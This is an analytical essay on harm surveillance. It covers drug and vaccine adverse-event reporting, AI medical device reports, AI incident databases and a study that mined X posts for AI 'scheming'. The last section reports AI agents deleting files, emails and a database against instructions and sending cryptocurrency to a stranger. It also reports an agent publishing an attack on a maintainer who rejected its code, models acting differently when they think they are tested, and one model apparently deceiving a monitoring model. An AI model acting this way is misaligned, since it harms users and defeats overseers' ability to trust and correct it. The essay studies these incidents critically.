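A large database holds far too many reports for anyone to compare by reading. Disproportionality analysis is a way of searching them for reactions that make up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Suppose a database contains 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a particular drug:

| | This reaction | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
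| This drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds of the reaction among the drug's reports by the odds among all the others:

(20 / 980) / (100 / 98,900) ≈ 20

If the reaction were as common in this drug's reports as in the rest, there would be about one report of it instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 12 to 33, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the drug had only 100 reports and two of them mentioned the reaction, the ratio would be the same but the interval would be wider, from about 5 to 83.

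The table contains no exposure data, so a ratio of 20 does not mean that the drug makes the reaction 20 times as likely. Twenty reports would amount to one per 500 people if 10,000 took the drug, and one per 500,000 if 10 million did. Neither figure would be the real risk, because an unknown share of cases went unreported.

The ratio can also change while the drug's effects stay the same. If another 980 patients report that they dislike the taste, it drops to 10. If a news story about a different drug prompts 1,000 reports of the same reaction, the first drug's ratio falls to about 1.8, and an analyst could easily overlook a real problem.

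*Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* tested methods of this kind on Korean reports, checking the results against a list of reactions chosen in advance. The most sensitive method found 51% of the listed reactions. A more cautious method produced the fewest signals, none of them false.

Someone must first assign each report a term from a medical dictionary. If coders split reports of a new harm among five existing terms, it may not look disproportionate under any of them. The original descriptions are still in the files, but someone has to read them to notice the harm.

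### VAERS and the Vaccine Safety Datalink

In the United States, anyone can report a suspected vaccine injury to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and FDA run together. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The agencies accept reports without judging whether the vaccine caused the injury.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses medical records. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes it as a collaboration between CDC and several large health care organisations, with weekly updates on who has received which vaccine and who has visited a hospital, emergency department or clinic. Researchers can therefore calculate how often an illness follows vaccination and compare that with the rate in other people or at other times. They can seldom do this with VAERS reports alone.

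### A bowel obstruction in 1999

Rotavirus is a major cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. The first licensed vaccine against it, RotaShield, received its US licence in August 1998. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. That difference could easily have been chance. But the harm was not strictly novel, because the difference was enough to put intussusception on the package insert and to have officials check VAERS for it early, as CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) explains.

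VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between December 1998 and early June 1999, and the total reached 15 by July 7. In the previous eight years, it had received four for all other vaccines combined.

CDC worked out how many cases to expect by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the weeks following those doses add up to roughly 29,000 infant-years. New York's hospitals had recorded 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years before the vaccine existed, so about 15 infants should have fallen ill in the week after a dose for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. VAERS had 11 such cases for the same period, so the count alone did not indicate a problem.

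CDC was worried anyway, because VAERS never receives every case and because 12 of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of a dose. It asked for data from Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in Northern California that was already monitoring the vaccine. There, the rate in the first week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this was based on a single baby, and the confidence interval was 0.7 to 50. Early figures from Minnesota also suggested a higher rate after vaccination.

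None of this was conclusive, but on July 16 CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. More data would arrive within months, and in most of the country the rotavirus season was still four to six months away, so waiting would do little harm.

CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) summarises two larger studies, which left no real doubt that the vaccine caused intussusception. The first compared 429 infants with the condition to 1,763 without it, and found it was 37 times as likely three to seven days after a first dose. The second used the records of 463,277 children in ten managed care organisations, the same kind of data as the Datalink's, and found it was 30 times as likely. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants who received it. The manufacturer withdrew it that October.

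By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, so many people evidently reported only after the announcement. CDC estimates that about half of all cases were never reported.

*Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that developers tested the next two rotavirus vaccines on more than 60,000 infants each, specifically to look for this problem, and found no increase. Later monitoring found an increase of about one or two cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024*. If half of the infants in each trial received the vaccine, a risk that small would have caused less than one extra case.

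By September 2007, VAERS reports for one of the new vaccines were clustering in the first week after vaccination, although the overall reporting rate was not raised. Two Datalink studies, with data up to 2010, found no increased risk. In hindsight, the cluster may have been an early sign of a real effect that the Datalink was too small to detect. A reassuring result from structured records is much more useful when researchers also state the smallest risk they could have detected.

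### Blood clots in 2021

The United States authorised Johnson & Johnson's (Janssen) COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use on February 27, 2021. On April 13, CDC and FDA recommended pausing its use after six reports of patients with clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Doctors in Europe had already described similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine, as Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, so American officials had some knowledge of the condition.

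*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases among about 8 million doses by April 21. Physicians at the two agencies had reviewed each case. Because officials also knew how many doses people had received, they could calculate reporting rates of 7.0 cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 in older women.

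Medical records would have been a slow way to find this. A records system covering 3% of those doses would have included about 240,000 vaccinated people and, at the rate reported to VAERS, less than one expected case. Delay would also have been dangerous, because doctors often treat clots with heparin, which patients with this syndrome should not receive.

The details in the reports mattered as much as their number. *Profiling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events by Statistical and Ontological Analysis* screened VAERS for the broader term "thrombosis" and flagged both the Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, although earlier studies had suggested no link for Pfizer's. A physician who reads that a patient had clots together with low platelets can tell the rare syndrome from the many ordinary clots.

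Patterns in a small number of cases can still mislead. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that the first 15 patients were all women, but that women made up 37 of the 54 patients identified among people vaccinated by the end of August.

Within days, the pause reduced willingness to take the vaccine from 49% to 19%, while willingness to take the alternatives stayed much higher. On April 23, CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination with a warning. They estimated from models that six more months of use would prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths, compared with 26 expected cases of the clotting syndrome.

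In October 2026 the US health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries to VAERS. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott objects that payment would increase recorded injuries whether or not real injuries increased. That seems right, and it would make reports from before and after the change hard to compare. More complete reporting could still help staff spot an unusual syndrome if they had time to check the reports.

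### Searching thousands of diagnoses at once

Intussusception was on a list of suspected harms before the first report arrived. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes tree-based scanning, a method of searching medical records for harms that nobody has named beforehand. Analysts arrange all diagnoses as a tree, with specific conditions such as paralytic ileus (a bowel that has stopped moving) as the leaves and groups such as diseases of the digestive system as the branches. A computer then tests every leaf and branch for more cases than expected among people who took the drug.

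Testing the branches helps when doctors have given the same new problem different names. Suppose people taking a drug have four bowel obstructions where analysts expected one, five cases of bloody stools instead of two, and six of severe vomiting instead of three. Chance would produce excesses at least that large about 2%, 5% and 8% of the time, so none of them would attract attention. But the branch that contains all three has 15 cases instead of 6, and chance would produce an excess at least that large about once in 700 times.

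With thousands of leaves and branches to test, even a one-in-700 result will turn up by luck. The computer therefore generates many artificial datasets in which the drug has no effect, searches each one the same way, and records the strongest excess it finds. If the strongest excess in the real data is larger than those in 990 of 1,000 artificial datasets, a drug with no effect would have only about a 1% chance of producing such a strong result anywhere on the tree. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for the overlap between branches.

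Another version also searches over time. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* used it to look for diagnoses that clustered in any period after vaccination, without choosing the period in advance. The method compares different weeks for the same people, so lasting differences between people, such as sex, can't explain the result.

*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found 44 studies that used or developed tree-based scanning. Sixteen looked for vaccine harms, and four used the Datalink. One of the reviewed simulation studies found that small samples could produce false alarms when a diagnosis had no background cases for comparison.

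However, the method needs a tree. A clinician must have seen the patient and entered a diagnosis, and the records must show who used the product. Scanning would probably have missed the vaping injuries of 2019 because medical records seldom list what people vape. An AI company has good records of who used its product, but usually none of what happened to them afterwards.

### Reports about AI medical devices

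Some AI products are regulated as medical devices and already fall under a reporting scheme of this kind. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and health professionals can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

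Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched it for reports on 823 devices that use AI and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of them. They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit their own counts, in which the top four product types account for 82%.

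The two products may not be unusually bad. Their manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting, and the database has no usage figures that would allow a comparison. Many of the glucose monitor reports described user errors, such as using an expired cartridge.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. According to both reports labelled as deaths, the device had nothing to do with the death. In another report, classified as an injury, a heart scan analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the company traced the error to a human analyst. That report was still useful, because a patient is harmed just as badly when the person operating the AI makes the mistake.

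More recently, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. Only 14 of the 43 had a matching report in MAUDE, and 22 had neither a matching MAUDE report nor a matching safety notice from any of 18 European countries.

This is discouraging, but it doesn't measure the sensitivity of the reports. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, which may have missed some matches, and a company can recall a device because its own tests found a fault. But a match did not have to predate the recall, so some of the 14 may have come too late to be a warning.

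Some AI failures would go unreported even if every doctor were diligent. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance may still not have the disease. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses. The same is true of a device that makes more errors for one ethnic group, or that becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless instead of reporting it.

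Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed, and that they check whether similar patients get similar results. This would provide some of the missing information, but only about changes the manufacturer knows of. A hospital that starts using a device on a different group of patients may not think to tell the manufacturer.

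## AI incident databases built from news reports

Most AI products have no reporting scheme like the one for medical devices. Researchers mostly learn what has gone wrong with chatbots, deepfakes or self-driving cars from public databases that people or software compile from news stories and other published accounts. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

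### How an incident gets into a database

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it belongs there. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to answer: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the AI helped to produce the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. For the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

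The first question excludes reports of a hazard or a general pattern. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of such reports in the review queue two years after the database's launch. Editors can now file them separately as "issues".

The AI Incident Database's incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Most submissions are news articles, but four of the five latest reports on its home page were notices from the organisations involved, including a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions (84%) by spring 2026. Anyone can submit a report, but what gets submitted depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people reads.

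*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD's monitor, AIM, automatically builds its entries from news reports. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news, and write a title, summary and labels for each entry. The software collects articles about an event for about four days, so a later story about the same event is likely to become a separate entry. AIM does not take public submissions yet, although the OECD is developing a way to accept them.

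In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, many of which would fail the AI Incident Database's test for inclusion. The OECD's written definition describes events, but seven of the 17 newest entries were warnings or forecasts, such as Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction. OECD software also labelled an anonymous, unverified claim about job losses an incident.

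The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that language models classify 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause, risk, harm and severity. Labelling had lagged before then, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 incidents had labels from a leading harm scheme.

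The severity ratings in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) are rough. Two experts independently rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best language model did at least as well on every scheme, but only after the team had revised the model's instructions using those ten incidents.

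| | AI Incident Database | AIM | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards | 1,600 incidents |
| Source of entries | Public submissions and editors' research | Automatic news scanning | The AI Incident Database |
| Who admits them | Human editors | Language models | No separate decision |
| Open parts | Submissions, full source text, written descriptions | News articles and written summaries | The original reports it classifies |
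| Fixed parts | The five-question test, optional classification schemes | Lists of harm types, industries and affected groups | 13 harm types, 7 risk domains and 24 subdomains |

### Testing the database against collision reports

California provides a rare reference record for AI incidents. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of collisions with the number of self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They call this 85 months, although those dates span 74.)

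The correlation was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised it to 0.199, which could still be chance.

The researchers also used the level and trend of each series to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

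κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Finally, they looked for dates when the average of each series shifted. The collision reports had five such shifts. The database had only two of these, in February 2021 and November 2024, plus one in October 2022 that did not appear in the collision reports.

News coverage can even rise as the danger falls. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but the database recorded slightly more incidents in the following months because the press was paying attention. That increase was small enough to be chance, but anyone relying only on the database would have missed the drop in collisions.

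The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database. It had no incidents in 46 of the months, which put those months in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that the collision series never entered. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months. The database also included incidents outside California and a 2021 entry about claims that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance features, which could never appear in a collision report.

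Small numbers also limit how well the two series could match. Suppose California averaged 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists reported a random 6% of them. The correlation would be only about 0.37, because a monthly count that is usually zero or one varies mostly by chance. So a better choice of stories would not have made the database a good measure of monthly collisions.

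### More harm or more use

Even a complete count of incidents can't show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* illustrates this with federal crash reports. Companies reported 537 crashes involving automated vehicles in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the distance these vehicles drove rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.5. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, but the crash rate would have risen only if the true figure were below about 108 million miles.

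The AI Incident Database recorded 39 self-driving car incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, the period for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage data. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles declined. They took this to suggest that incident counts reflect growing use rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance, and the mileage data covered only California, while the incidents were not limited to that state.

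Incidents can also be measured as a share of all AI news, and the OECD notes that this share has fallen. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks which of them gain or lose coverage relative to the rest. This is a sensible use of the data, but a falling share of coverage does not show that harm has fallen.

### The case for expert judgement

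Abraham and colleagues conclude that software can't reliably determine a phase from the database alone. They propose that expert panels decide after reviewing the counts, the statistics and the reports themselves, much as public health officials did when they declared phases of the COVID-19 pandemic.

To show how this could work, they read the database's self-driving car reports without using the collision data. They excluded Tesla incidents because a human was supposed to supervise those cars. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so total risk depends mainly on miles driven. The reports revealed three important changes: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023.

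This is a more sensible way to use the reports than counting them, since a reader can tell a new service from a new burst of publicity. But the people who demonstrated it had analysed the collision data for the same paper, and these events were already well known. A proper test would ask experts to judge an unfamiliar technology before seeing the reference record.

Deepfakes have no reference record. Abraham and colleagues analyzed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Their stand-in for exposure was the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They adjusted for public attention using Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted risk rose abruptly in March 2022 and stayed elevated for the remaining 43 months, whereas the raw incident count did not rise sharply until 2023. They say deepfake harm has become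 endemic.

The result held up under different model settings, but it could still be wrong, because nearly the same method had just done badly in the one field where its results could be checked. GitHub stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, not how many fakes people make with it. The analysis also used data up to 2025, so it does not show that anyone could have spotted the change in March 2022.

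People want judgements about how common a harm is, even when the evidence is weak. In February 2026 the database's blog published Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup*, a summary of 108 new incidents that included the line "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model." Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

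### A narrower question, and the option of not answering

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* starts with a narrowly defined question. The analyst has to name the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe, which together define the incidents to count and the denominator for their rate. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads each year.

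The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources, and then experts' estimates. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Otherwise the two trends together give a label:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
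| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Deepfake scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were both rated "unclassifiable". Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts often go unreported. This rating is more useful here than a trend line because it shows which data someone needs to collect.

### One entry, thousands of people

The framework's main example is the number of conversations each year in which AI systems encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two entries that fully matched this description for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered, for a total of two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

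Both matches from 2024 were individual suicides. The 2025 matches were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three entries about broader patterns. Two of the broader entries produced nearly all of the total. One covered OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms. Recorded harm rose either a few-fold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on how an analyst treats these two entries.

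The larger figure doesn't answer the question anyway. A user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has not necessarily received a harmful reply.

AIM had the opposite problem, with many entries for the same few events. A similar search found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

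The framework's search procedure calls for abstaining if either period has fewer than three full matches, so the researchers could not get the trend from the database and used other sources, mainly OpenAI's published figures. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations of this kind in 2024 and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, the estimates were 12 million and 4 million. Total harm rose but exposure rose faster, so the trend is labeled "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave that label a weight of only 59%.

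The finding depends almost entirely on data from one company, OpenAI. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so their estimate of harm per conversation is that share. OpenAI had measured it on challenging conversations, and the researchers applied it to all relevant conversations with every chatbot. Even so, the databases contain only a handful of individual cases from a year in which chatbots may have given millions of bad replies.

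### A database can miss most cases and still contain the first

These are serious weaknesses in a measure of how much harm AI does, but they matter much less for noticing unexpected harms. An analyst can notice a new harm from one clear report, or perhaps a few, while measuring a trend requires knowing the exposure and having a roughly constant share of cases reported.

If journalists cover 5% of the cases of some harm and later 10%, the number of reports doubles even if the harm has not changed. But with 45 cases, the chance of at least one report rises only from 90% to 99%. Coverage this low is realistic. The AI Incident Database has never recorded more than four self-driving car incidents in a month, so its total for 2024 can be at most about 9% of the number of crashes that companies reported that year.

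The press also favors new kinds of events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists novelty, drama and an obvious link to AI among the features that make an incident likely to enter a database. A death that a family blames on a chatbot may be national news the first time and get no coverage the hundredth. This preference makes incident counts misleading but helps with finding first cases. It also fits the influenza study, in which counts of news stories were a poor guide to when an ordinary outbreak had begun.

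There is little evidence that the databases reveal new harms. Neither Abraham and colleagues nor the classification framework's paper tested this, and the paper states that applying the framework "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". Self-driving car collisions and deepfakes were already familiar problems when the researchers studied them. To test this directly, researchers could list harms that companies or regulators now recognise, find the date the first matching entry was added to the database, and compare it with the date each organisation first acted.

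That test would have to use the date an editor added the entry, not the date of the event. Between May and July 2026, for example, the database added a wrongful arrest from June 2021 in which Maryland police had allegedly relied on facial recognition. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. A few very late reports account for much of this delay, and the researchers' fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days.

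A database of published accounts contains only harms that somebody has already noticed and written about, but it can bring together stories that few people would otherwise see side by side. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes reading local coverage of faked election videos in Kosovo and then searching for earlier cases that had attracted little attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added in the three months the roundup covers concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what an editor chose to research. The search worked well for finding overlooked cases, and it suggests that many other countries have similar stories that nobody has collected.

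### Harms that make poor news stories

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six stages that an incident has to pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, connect it with AI, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If half the incidents at each stage got through, only one in 64 would end up in the database.

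Some harms are much more likely than others to reach a database built from news reports. A shocking chatbot reply to an articulate English speaker has a good chance of being recorded. The framework's example of a harm unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue the lender, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern. The chance of a report in such a case may be close to zero, so even thousands of cases may not produce one.

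Harms that leave visible evidence are also more likely to be reported. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. A journalist can show readers a fake video, but someone denied a loan by an algorithm may not know that an algorithm was involved.

The rules for entries also make diffuse harms harder to record. Editors of the AI Incident Database first check whether there was a specific event, and Atherton and McGregor tell them to file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates one incident at a time, so it does not capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. These rules keep the records clear and checkable, but someone looking for slow, widespread harms should therefore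 read the issues as carefully as the incidents.

Other harms get into a database, but under a label too broad to identify them. In December 2026 AIM recorded a lawsuit by parents in eight US states who alleged that Google's Gemini was eroding their children's critical thinking at school. AIM labelled the harm type "Other", as it did for a story about Chinese companies avoiding chip export controls and one about weaknesses in encryption. Someone who looked only at the totals for each type of harm would not learn of the parents' complaint.

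The best protection against this is to keep the full text of the reports. The MIT tracker began with ten types of harm and later added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true). It could apply the new categories to old incidents because the AI Incident Database had kept the original reports. Language models have also made that text easier to search. When the framework's researchers had a model look for chatbot incidents that matched a question, its average agreement with human raters was 0.81, compared with 0.68 between the humans. Only four people took part, so the difference means little, but the model was good enough to pick out entries for a person to read. Someone still has to think of the question, and the search will miss any incident described only in social media posts that nobody submitted.

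## Searching public posts and chat logs for unforeseen AI harms

Some people who run into a strange AI failure post a screenshot online and never think to report it to a database. Software can search those posts. Companies that run chatbots can also search their chat logs, including the many conversations that nobody complained about. Both methods start from the posts and conversations themselves rather than from counts, so in principle either could detect a harm that has no category yet.

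### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched public posts on X (formerly Twitter) for scheming. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share. They also counted behaviour that met only half of this definition, such as an agent openly deleting files against instructions. The search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026.

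| Stage | What remained | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | |
| First screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of at least 5 out of 9 from a stronger model | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Merging of duplicates | 698 incidents | 78% |

The broad keyword search looked for posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, and included a term from one of two lists. The first list covered misbehaviour, with more than 1,000 variants of 175 basic terms such as "sabotage" and "without permission". The second covered reactions, including "yikes", "whoa", "can't believe" and a skull emoji.

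The list of reactions is probably the study's best idea for finding novel harms. Someone who has just lost years of photographs may have no name for what the AI did, but may well write "yikes". Ghana's volunteers had a similar item on their list, which was to report anything that was making their neighbours anxious.

A cheap model then read every post, with instructions to keep doubtful cases. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts, including text in screenshots, and scored the strength of the evidence. A post without a transcript of the AI's behaviour scored 0. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that looked like scheming or one of its two components, but with some weakness, such as a partial transcript or a trivial effect.

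The same model gave each post a separate score for "unknown unknowns", from 0 for behaviour that AI safety researchers already discuss widely to 4 for something that challenges their assumptions. Such a score is sensible, but the paper reports no results for it, so readers can't tell whether it picked out anything new. A language model could also easily rate as new something that researchers have been discussing for months, because its knowledge stops at its training date.

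Finally, software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. One story, about an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The merging was imprecise. For example, the researchers counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although they described two of the posts in their notes as later reports of events already on the list and a third as a round-up.

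### What the posts revealed

Most of the harm was minor or reversible. In some of the more serious cases, AI systems deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work, wiped a drive full of photographs and client files, or sent about $270,000 in cryptocurrency tokens to a stranger.

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. People learned of this because Shambaugh wrote about it. The attack is a good candidate for a novel harm because few reporting forms would have had a heading for it, and the person harmed was not a user of the agent.

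The researchers also describe behaviours they believe earlier research missed. For example, some models mistook ordinary requests for tests and adjusted their answers accordingly. In another case, one model seemed to deceive a second model that summarised its reasoning, but the evidence was a screenshot the researchers could not authenticate.

The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi objects that the report relies more on its language than on its data. This is partly fair, since 516 of the 698 incidents (74%) received the lowest qualifying score, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that incompetence may explain the worst losses better than scheming does. Whether an incident counts as scheming matters less to someone looking for harm, though, because the owner of a wiped drive is harmed either way.

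### Most of the incidents are still signals

The two language models performed what is called triage in disease surveillance. The researchers then verified only some cases, by looking into the background of incidents that interested them. They suggest contacting the people who posted as a further step.

The evidence for most incidents is also thin. The researchers' eight largest confirmed groups of duplicates contain 155 posts, which leaves 740 posts for the other 690 incidents, so at least 640 incidents (92%) rest on a single post.

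To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and then agreed on a consensus score for each. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus at 0.77, the highest of nine models, but this does not mean it was better than the experts. A consensus of two people is less erratic than either of them alone, so a third expert as reliable as the first two would have been expected to reach about 0.76.

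A test on 52 posts is also too small to show how many of the 895 were false positives. If the model wrongly passed one in 500 of the posts it read, 367 of the 895 would be false positives, but a sample of 52 would still have a 90% chance of containing no such error. The test did not cover the cheap model either, which had already discarded 3.2 million posts.

Faked posts are another risk, because anybody can edit a screenshot. The scoring instructions penalise jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but a careful forger would avoid these. A link to a shared conversation is much harder to fake, but many of the most serious cases involve agents working on a user's computer, where a screenshot may be the only record the user can post.

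As with the news databases, fakes are a bigger problem for measuring trends than for finding harms. An investigator who follows up a fake loses a few hours, but every undetected fake inflates the monthly total.

### A fivefold rise with no denominator

The study's most quoted result is a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose about 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI going wrong doesn't explain the increase. A constant rate of scoring errors doesn't explain it either, because even if all 65 incidents in the first month had been false positives, the same error rate would have produced only about 110 in the last.

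But neither comparison accounts for how much people were using AI agents. Companies released several models and tools for running agents during those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, in November 2025. If five times as many people were giving agents access to their files by March, the count could have risen fivefold with no change in how the agents behaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make the same point and add that reporting habits may have changed. After the story of the deleted emails spread, for example, other people may have decided to post about their own lost files, or learned to attach the kind of transcript that scores well.

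The think tank has since turned the prototype into a continuing project called the Loss of Control Observatory. It still relies on users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the Observatory's warning that its figures depend on how many people use AI and how willing they are to talk about problems.

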